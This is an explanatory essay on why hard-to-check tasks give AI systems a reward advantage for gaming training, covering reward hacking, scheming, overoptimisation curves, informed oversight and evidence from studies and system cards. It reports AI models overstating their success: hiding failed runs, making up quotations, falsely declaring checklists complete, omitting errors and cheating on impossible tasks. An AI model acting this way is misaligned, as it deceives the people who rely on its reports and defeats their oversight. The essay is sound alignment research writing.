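# Tasks that are hard to evaluate, and the reward advantage they give to gaming training

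## Which tasks are hard to evaluate, and what does it mean to game training?

A task is hard to evaluate when the grader cannot reliably tell good work from work that only looks good. Employers, journal editors and funding agencies have long faced this problem. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems partly by grading their output. Developers now want these systems to do research, strategy and software projects that run for days, and grades are least reliable on this kind of work. A system trained on unreliable grades may learn to make its work look successful, which sometimes earns a better grade than honest work that plainly reports its failures.

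### From a score to behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, either by writing an answer or, on a longer job, by running commands and editing files for hours. A grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle often repeats hundreds of thousands of times. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning a way of choosing outputs. The *overseer* is whoever or whatever judges the attempts, which can be a person, an AI judge, or people with AI help.

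Suppose the policy answers one question four times and the scores are 8, 5, 5 and 2. The average is 5, so a typical algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly where they were. The overseer's opinion affects the weights only through these scores. Whatever earned the first answer its 8 therefore becomes more common, whether that was correctness or a confident opening summary. The overseer also doesn't score the behaviour directly. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a process that first collects information about what the model did, after which a person, another model or an automatic process scores that information.

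The score can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters compare outputs and say which they prefer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, used about 50,000 comparisons for about 300,000 training episodes, each a single attempt from start to finish (Leike, 2022, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*). There are fewer comparisons than episodes because developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences and let it score the rest. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model a proxy (quoted in Willison, 2024). It measures what looks good to people, and a model that trains on it for too long finds answers that game it.

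An AI judge can also supply the score directly, usually by reading the output against written criteria. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the score by comparing a final answer with a known one, running a set of tests, or checking a formal proof line by line. Programs are consistent and cheap to run, but they need something definite to check. Karpathy asked how anyone would write an objective reward for an article summary or a joke.

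### Crisp, fuzzy, and hard to supervise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. On a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper also separates fuzzy tasks by how well people judge them. A fuzzy task is easy to supervise if people still judge it correctly, and hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws matter because the model learns errors that graders make consistently, whereas random errors spoil some episodes but largely cancel out over thousands of them.

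Proving a theorem is a crisp task, meaning it has a settled answer, though a particular grader may not find it. A checker can verify a proof written in a formal language. If the proof is in ordinary prose, experts who work through it will eventually agree on whether it is correct, but a hurried reader may accept a false one. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the failures of current models.

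Spotting a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus, but almost everyone gets it right. Research conclusions are also fuzzy, and they are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 made them give it up. Company strategy is also fuzzy and hard to supervise. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described economic policy as a similar case and said he did not know whether anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good.

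Some parts of a week-long software project are "crisp", such as whether the tests pass. Other parts take judgement, such as deciding whether the tests cover what the customer needed, whether another engineer could maintain the code, and which requirement to drop when two conflict. A reader commenting on Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*, points out that judgement calls occur throughout long "crisp" tasks, so an overseer cannot isolate the fuzzy part and check it separately.

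The term *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* will stand for work that has both problems, unclear criteria and flawed judges.

### Why evaluation fails

Several different things go wrong when people grade difficult work, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a grader could find the flaw but doesn't have enough time, a problem that more money can solve until the budget runs out. Leike thought InstructGPT's 300,000 episodes were few enough for people to label every one by hand. That is true for short answers, but if each episode were a software project that took a day to review, the same number would take 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 people working for a year. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *benchmarking real work*, aims to reduce the review time by having engineers grade an AI's attempt at a job they have just finished themselves, since they already know where the difficulties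 are.

Lack of expertise is partly a matter of money too. Leike's 2022 essay uses the example of food supplements, which often do not contain what the label claims. Shoppers can't check this themselves, but a laboratory could. Bowkis and colleagues note that some tasks are hard for a layperson to supervise but easy for a specialist, in which case the solution is to hire one. This doesn't work when no specialist is good enough, and they warn that some future AI-generated research may rest on concepts that no human can follow.

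Other work is hard to evaluate because its quality only becomes clear with time, and spending more money mostly doesn't help. Leike considers an AI system that designs a drug from predictions it cannot explain. Human trials would reveal much about the drug, but not its very slow side effects. The results of a company strategy may take years to appear, and by then the market has changed and nobody can observe what the rejected alternative would have done.

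Other tasks are hard to evaluate because they have no agreed standard. Two competent reviewers with unlimited time can still differ over whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Hiring a hundred more gives a more precise estimate of expert opinion, but expert opinion can be wrong, as it was about the aether. Repeated testing and revision sometimes settle such questions. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are not. The process is probably too slow to help during a training run.

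Finally, the overseer may see only the finished work and not how it was done. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project to reproduce a published finding and test some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Someone who reads only the final write-up has little chance of noticing. Complete logs, and people paid to read them, would fix much of this, but only if the readers know what to look for. Leike notes that someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the code.

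### Four ways to go wrong, and one failed experiment

Suppose a policy must test whether a new method makes a model more accurate and write a report. Of the six planned runs, four show no gain, one shows a small gain, and one crashes. The intended behaviour is to say that the method did not work in this test, give all five results and mention the crash. The overseer reads only the report and tends to give higher scores to positive findings and work that looks finished.

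*Reward hacking* means getting high reward through an error in the reward signal instead of through the intended behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Let S(π) be the average score that a policy π earns and V(π) the average true value of its work. The score is hackable if there are two policies with S(π₂) > S(π₁) and V(π₂) < V(π₁). Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by this standard, according to the textbook, and this includes reward functions that are programs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites earlier work in which hacking alone was enough to solve some of the main benchmarks almost perfectly.

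In the example, the reward-hacking policy puts the one favourable run in the headline and leaves out the other four. It can do this without understanding anything about training, because similar reports scored well before and the updates made them common. The *appearance–substance gap* is the difference between how good the report looks to the overseer and how good it is. The *reward advantage* is the extra reward that a gaming policy can expect over one that does the task as intended.

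Greenblatt uses the term *apparent-success-seeking* for a fairly general tendency to make work look successful, at the expense of other aims if necessary. He thinks most of it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, with no single plan behind them. A model with this tendency might open its report with a list of completed steps and tick marks, call the result "promising", and mention a crash only in a limitations section near the end, worded so that it doesn't quite reveal that a run is missing. The report might contain no outright lies. When Greenblatt asked models directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically answered right away that they had not.

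On Carlsmith's definition, a model is *training gaming* if it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims to do well by some part of that process. He compares such a model to an engineer who makes widgets with the performance review in mind. The training-gaming policy works out which report this overseer will score highest, here the flattering one, and writes it. If the overseer instead rewarded candour about failure, the same policy would write a candid report. An honest report is therefore weak evidence that the policy is not gaming. The policy with the bad habits, by contrast, would probably keep overselling until further training gradually weakened those habits.

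*Scheming*, in Carlsmith's sense, is training gaming in order to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AI systems. The scheming policy also writes whatever scores best, but it does so because good performance might, for instance, keep training from changing its goals or win it a position of more trust. Its report on the failed experiment could match the training gamer's word for word or, if the overseer is careful, match the honest one. These policies differ in their motives, which are discussed later.

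Bowkis and colleagues use "scheming" more broadly, for any agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. By that definition, a policy that hid the four bad runs as part of a deliberate plan to get a good grade could count as scheming even if it had no interest in power. From here on, "scheming" has the narrower sense unless noted otherwise.

### Is checking easier than doing?

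If overseers could always check work more easily than a policy can produce it, much of the problem would be reduced to finding the resources to check it. Leike has argued for years that checking is normally easier. His 2022 essay, written while he worked at OpenAI, begins with computer science, where most researchers believe that many problems have solutions that are far easier to verify than to find. Similarly, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

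Leike extends the claim to research, citing an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that writing such a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the highest-rated papers. The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since reviewers can share a blind spot. Leike says only that the claim holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

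He also argues, independently of those figures, that if research on aligning AI (making it do what its developers intend) were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution alone. In his 2023 talk he added that machines can help with checking. People are bad at finding bugs in a large code base, but confirming a bug is much easier if a second model, a *critic*, points to the line and gives an input that breaks it. Methods of this kind, meant to let weaker overseers judge stronger systems correctly, are called *scalable oversight*.

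Leike also lists exceptions, where evaluating is harder than doing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Code that is too risky to run may be easier to rewrite from scratch than to check for hidden flaws. Work built to deceive an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. This last exception matters most for training, which can adjust a model hundreds of thousands of times towards whatever its evaluators approve. NeurIPS authors want to impress reviewers, but they have not been through that process. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter thought this problem was fatal to Leike's plan to automate alignment research, because selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer, and evaluating them is then no longer easier than producing them. Another participant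 answered that nobody knows how large that effect is.

Leike raised a similar worry in his talk but remained hopeful. By January 2026, he was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, but he reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team's oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. He did not really know why. The team's best guess was that extra reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which the team had trustworthy answers.

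## Why can looking good earn more reward than being good?

Hiding a failure earns more reward than admitting it whenever the grader passes hidden failures more often. A simple model, using illustrative rather than measured numbers, shows how large this advantage is and what changes it.

### A model with four numbers

Suppose a policy attempts a task many times. The grader passes or fails each attempt, and a pass earns a reward of 1. Real work succeeds with probability p. The grader passes a true success with probability t, a plainly reported failure with probability f, and a failure disguised as a success with probability g.

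An honest policy can expect a reward of pt + (1 − p)f. A policy that does exactly the same work but disguises its failures can expect pt + (1 − p)g. The difference is the reward advantage:

(1 − p)(g − f)

If p = 0.4, t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and g = 0.6, then 40 out of 100 attempts succeed, and the grader passes 36 of those. The honest policy reports the other 60 as failures, and the grader passes 6 of them, for an average reward of 0.42. The gaming policy disguises the same 60, and the grader passes 36 of them, for an average reward of 0.72 and an advantage of 0.30. The advantage doesn't depend on t, the grader's skill at recognising good work, because both policies do the same good work.

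A policy could also skip the work and fake a success every time. It would earn 0.60, which is still more than an honest policy earns, but 0.12 less than a policy that does the work first and disguises only its failures. If training also penalizes time or computing, and the penalty for doing the work is more than 0.12, faking every success earns the most reward.

Now improve the grader so that it passes only one disguised failure in five.

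| Policy | Reward with g = 0.6 | Reward with g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work, reports failures | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Does the work, disguises failures | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Skips the work, fakes success | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The advantage of disguise falls to 0.06, and skipping the work now earns less than half of what honesty does.

A developer could also close the gap by giving admitted failures a higher reward. Raising f to 0.6 removes the advantage of disguise completely, but it also weakens the incentive to succeed. A policy that never attempts the task and says so then earns 0.60 as well, and honest work earns only 0.12 more than that, down from 0.32 more.

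The model assumes that the policy recognizes its own failures. Often it doesn't, so even an honest policy submits some failures as successes. The model also treats g as fixed, but training changes which failures the policy produces and how it presents them.

### How training finds the grader's mistakes

This process doesn't require any intention to deceive. Suppose a policy writes 100 flawed reports. Half contain an obvious error, which the grader misses 10% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which it misses 80% of the time. The grader passes 5 reports with obvious errors and 40 with subtle ones, so 89% of the flawed reports that earn a reward contain a subtle error. The next update makes reports like the rewarded ones more common. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect the mistakes in AI-generated research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch,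 and say these mistakes may get harder to spot as training continues. They add that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases, so a second agent from the same family may be an unreliable check on the first.

Small advantages add up over many rounds of training. Suppose a developer keeps only the attempts that pass, trains the next version to imitate them, and repeats. At the start, one attempt in ten comes from a habit of disguising failures. With the poor grader (g = 0.6), that habit accounts for about 62% of attempts after five rounds. With the better grader (g = 0.2), it takes twenty rounds to reach that share. The better grader only slows the spread, but something else, such as separate training for honesty, might stop it, and a small advantage is easier to outweigh than a large one.

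### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of what happens as a policy trains harder against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. They called it the gold model and defined its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised the policy against a small model's score while tracking the gold score.

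They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training at all: the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the original policy, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

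- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where R is 0 for the original policy. The constant α gives the gain in true quality per unit of distance, before any erosion, and β says how fast the gain erodes. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, while the score that the policy is optimising mostly keeps climbing. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n does most good at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the whole gain has gone and the chosen answers are no better than random ones.

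Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning, however, has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it probably fails there.

Gao and colleagues found that true quality falls with more optimisation, instead of just levelling off. They mainly blame outputs unlike any that the reward model learned from, and this effect accounts for most of β. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model scores long answers highly even when the policy has started to write far too much. If the only error in the score were independent random noise, picking the highest scores would select partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If the two varied equally and both followed the bell curve, half of the apparent improvement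 would be real, and more optimisation would never make the answers worse.

These curves leave out errors in the labels themselves, which are the most important problem for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, so it measures only how badly a small reward model copies it. Human labels, however, can be wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even a reward model that predicted human approval perfectly would reward that behavior.

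The same distinction limits a common remedy, which is to collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a final score βd log k higher than a single round over distance d would. New labels correct the reward model about the outputs the policy now produces, but if the labellers miss the same flaw in every round, the new labels repeat the mistake.

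Later work has confirmed the shape of the curves and extended it to other training methods. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length, the best-known problem, did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

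In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much additional labelling would help, and derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The log M term arises because, in their model, comparisons give no information about outputs that nobody compared, so a policy can do no better than choose the best output in the data. The data contain at most 2M outputs, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

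Real reward models generalise to outputs they have not seen, so the theory might not have held in practice. The researchers tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and doubling the gain at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

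Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which combining several reward models, or lowering the score where the reward model's estimate is uncertain, reduced the damage. According to the title of one paper they cite, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### What a smarter grader may still not know

More labels and larger reward models help with flaws that a grader could in principle detect. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different obstacle, the informed oversight problem. A grader can be more intelligent than the policy and still lack information the policy had when it produced its output.

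*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states that, for training to succeed, the grader's score must estimate an output's true value so well that the policy cannot predict where the score is wrong. As far as the policy can tell, maximising the score is then the same as maximising the value. A grader more intelligent than the policy may still not meet this condition, because the policy may have had thoughts while producing its output that the grader never has.

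In one of the entry's examples, the policy is given a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions and must submit a partly filled grid that can be completed. It solves the whole puzzle and submits a few of the squares. The grader may be the better solver, but most of the solutions it finds will not match those squares, so it cannot tell whether the grid can be completed. In another example, some pictures of cats carry a secret message encoded in the pixels. If the grader cannot detect the message, it has to give every picture the same score.

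To such a grader, a disguised failure looks exactly like a success, so g equals t. With the earlier numbers, both are 0.9, so the policy would earn 0.9 whether or not it did the work, and the reward advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.48.

The grader could get help more easily with the Sudoku than with the cat picture. According to a comment in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry, the Sudoku policy can justify its answer by showing the full solution, and it is easy to reward the policy for doing so. No similarly short proof exists that a picture contains no hidden message. A proof could only show that it does contain one, and a policy that has hidden a message has no reason to supply that proof. The failed experiment in the previous section, with its crash and its four unhelpful runs, is more like the cat picture. A complete log would prove that the policy left runs out of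 its report, but no sentence in the report can prove that it left nothing out, and a policy that knows about the missing runs gains by not disclosing them.

Designers could let the grader see the policy's reasoning as well as its output. This works if the grader can understand the reasoning, which, as jessicat points out, requires it to know something about how the policy thinks. The grader could read a written chain of thought, as long as the text reflects what actually drove the choice. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, by Saunders, proposes a method for cases where the designers can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that can expose the concealment. Describing such a set for tasks in general and estimating the chance of detection are both still unsolved problems for the proposal.

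A grader could instead fail everything it can't verify. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano illustrates the drawback with an imagined AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do. In the model, a stricter grader lowers t along with g. If g falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and t from 0.9 to 0.5, the advantage of disguise drops to 0.06, as it did with the better grader, but honest work now earns only 0.16 more than a policy that admits failure without trying, half the previous difference. Training then pushes less strongly towards good work that people cannot yet do themselves.

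### Does the advantage last?

On a fixed task, the reward advantage of gaming shrinks as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to disguise. With f = 0.1 and g = 0.6, the advantage is 0.30 when the policy succeeds 40% of the time, 0.05 at 90%, and 0.005 at 99%. Gaming might therefore be a temporary phase of training.

There are two reasons to doubt this. First, disguising failures slows the improvement that would make disguise unnecessary. When an honest policy turns a failure into a success, its chance of a pass rises from f to t, a gain of 0.8. When a policy that disguises its failures makes the same improvement, its chance rises from g to t, a gain of only 0.3. If the grader cannot tell disguised failures from real successes at all, the gain is zero and the reward does not push the policy to get better.

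The other is that training moves on to harder tasks. When every attempt at a task passes, all the scores are equal, so an algorithm that compares attempts with their average has nothing to adjust. Developers then have good reason to bring in harder tasks, on which p is low again. This argument rests on incentives, not on records of how companies choose training tasks, but it fits their desire for systems that work at the edge of their abilities. Bowkis and colleagues expect checking to get harder too, at least in alignment research, because more capable agents can produce more complex work, such as elaborate experiments. If nobody can do a task, p = 0 and the advantage is the full g − f. Current models already cheat on such tasks fairly often.

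An optimist could reply that graders improve along with policies, since developers can build each new grader from the latest model, give it more labels, and let it use the same tools as the policy. Gao's experiments give this some support. True quality kept rising for longer with larger reward models, and a larger policy did not exploit a given reward model any more than a smaller one did. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between the gold score and the reward model's score was almost the same. If that held in general, enlarging both the policy and the reward model would reduce exploitation.

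I would not rely heavily on this result, and neither do its authors. They compared only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and warn that neither could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They expect that their formulas may break down for models that can. The result also doesn't cover flaws that the labellers miss. A grader built from the newest model may be able to follow every step of a report and still be unable to tell which runs the policy left out.

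Which view is right depends on p for the tasks that training has moved on to, and on g − f for the failures that the current policy produces. If harder tasks cut p from 0.4 to 0.2, g must fall from 0.6 to 0.475 to keep the advantage at 0.30. But even if p drops from 0.4 to zero, the advantage grows by only two thirds if g − f stays the same. After that, harder tasks can increase it only by making disguised failures harder to catch. In the long run, the advantage therefore depends mostly on g, and so on whether graders get better at catching disguised failures faster than training gets better at producing ones they miss.

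Measuring g requires fresh output from the policy now in training. A grader that catches 80% of last year's disguised failures may do worse on this year's, because training has since removed the kinds it catches and kept the kinds it misses. Measuring g also requires tasks with known answers, which hard-to-supervise work by its nature lacks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is work that a specialist can judge and a layperson can't, with the layperson as grader and the specialist's verdict as the truth. The other is completed research that is too recent for the model to have learned the result. Both measure g on problems that somebody has solved, and g may well be higher on problems that nobody has solved.

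## How do current models behave on work that is hard to check?

On long or difficult tasks, recent AI models often report more success than they achieved. The evidence comes mainly from one experienced user's account and from tests that developers publish with new models. Neither can show that training caused the behaviour, but an older experiment on much smaller models can, because it compared the same models before and after training.

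### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a language model's work from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure the proportion of wrong outputs that people accepted, which is g in the previous section's model.

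In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced the work.

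For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. The correlation between this reward and an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators.

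| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions the model failed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin between the two answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort. With only ten programming evaluators, however, that task's result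 is barely statistically significant.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did it better. In one case it invented a quotation full of economic estimates about open-access publishing, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also argued more consistently than the original, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

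The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, although the model had never seen them, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. Wen and colleagues show a pair of wrong programs in which only the trained model's passed every test the evaluator wrote, even though it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

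When the researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed rewards, those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flaws in the reward were therefore responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

The short time limits make the result less general. The evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take most people about 15 minutes to read. Paying for more time could fix this, and the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with careful experts. However, real graders are often in a hurry too, and the models were tiny by current standards.

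### One user's account of Claude

The most detailed description of recent models is Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He gives them large research and engineering jobs and often lets them work unsupervised for long periods. Among other complaints, he says Opus 4.5 left parts of a research project undone without telling him.

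The models often stopped early. Opus 4.5 tended to declare a job finished just before it filled its 200,000-token context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Opus 4.6 has a window of 1 million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model would cite time constraints that did not exist or say it had left the matter for future work. Greenblatt told the model to be thorough, then added a checklist, and then added a program that would not let it exit until it printed a sentence declaring the checklist complete. The model sometimes printed the sentence without having done the work. Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but he calls this false declaration a lie.

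The models also left out bad news. One ran a script to set up new computers and said only that the job was done, although the script had reported errors. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines. Another time, several copies of Opus 4.6 had worked separately on raising a score, and he asked a model to merge their approaches. One copy had gotten its high score by blatant cheating. The merging model didn't flag this, so he spent time refining a mixture that included the cheat. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

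Greenblatt's most detailed example is a job in which he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure some code. Most of the code was ordinary Python, which finishes each operation before starting the next. He wanted it to use "async" functions, which let a program do other work while it waits, and to be interruptible at various points. The model first wrote a plan that stated this goal clearly and included testing.

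The model then wrote async versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they exercised had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. Greenblatt checked quickly and found that things didn't work. When he asked how the new code worked, the model didn't mention what was missing. It said it had not done the conversion only when he asked directly. He then told it to remove the old versions and make everything async. It did part of this, again without saying that the rest was undone, and he had to prompt it several more times.

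He suspects that training taught the model several habits that made it less likely to change things. Training punishes models for failing tests and for altering existing ones, since altering tests is a common way to cheat. Moving the tests to the new functions could have revealed that those functions didn't work. If he is right, a penalty meant to prevent one kind of reward hacking encouraged the model to leave the work undone.

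Cheating was worst when the task was very hard, no program could grade it cleanly, and the cheat was close to something the model had good reason to do. In security work, for example, a model can have good reason to simulate part of an attack while building the rest, but models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as real. On some sets of tasks with these features, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

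That estimate comes from one person's experience, and the essay contains no controlled measurements. Greenblatt says his usage is unusual, and he expects these problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with the model on typical software tasks. His projects changed around when Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't properly compare the two models. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less but is weaker on loosely specified tasks. A commenter on the essay described similar conduct in AI Village, where agents marked exercises in a hacking challenge as completed without doing them and used a chess engine in a tournament between agents.

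### Tasks with no honest solution

Developers can measure some of this behaviour by giving the model an impossible programming task. Any apparent success is then false, so the only honest response is to report failure.

Anthropic measures how often a model tries to cheat the tests on such tasks, with and without an instruction not to. The post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives the figures from Anthropic's safety report for that model.

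| Claude model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% | 32.5 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 points |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 17.5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 12.5 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 7.5 points |

All ten rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each is based on about 40 attempts. If so, the gap between Mythos Preview and the 45% models is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 would be 18 attempts against 5, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The default rate did not improve across three versions of Opus, but the latest version was better at obeying an explicit instruction.

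Telling a model not to cheat does not always help. Anthropic also tested models on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of results for Mythos Preview, reports that this model's cheating rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% when it was told not to cheat, while the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave a near-final version of GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests of this type. The 29% can't be compared with Anthropic's 45%, because Apollo counted false claims and Anthropic counted attempts to cheat. A model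 could cheat and admit it, or claim success without trying to cheat.

Bowkis and colleagues cite both figures as the extreme case of a general pattern in which bad behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. The figures support a link with difficulty, but they are weaker evidence about fuzzy work. The experimenters know the task is impossible, so they can tell at once that a claim of success is false. On a real research project, nobody would know whether the task was impossible.

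### Gaming or inability?

A model may submit bad work because training taught it to present failures as successes, or because it didn't notice the failure. Greenblatt is often unsure which explanation applies. When a model quietly relaxed the conditions of a hard problem until the answer was worthless, he thought it had partly misunderstood the problem and partly neglected to check, perhaps because training had not penalized this.

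His main evidence against mere inability is that the models usually admitted the problem as soon as he asked. He once had AIs build a dataset of questions that should have taken several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one step. When he asked a model to show him some of the data, it presented a neat sample and raised no concern. It spotted the flaw immediately when he asked if there were any issues, so it was evidently able to find it.

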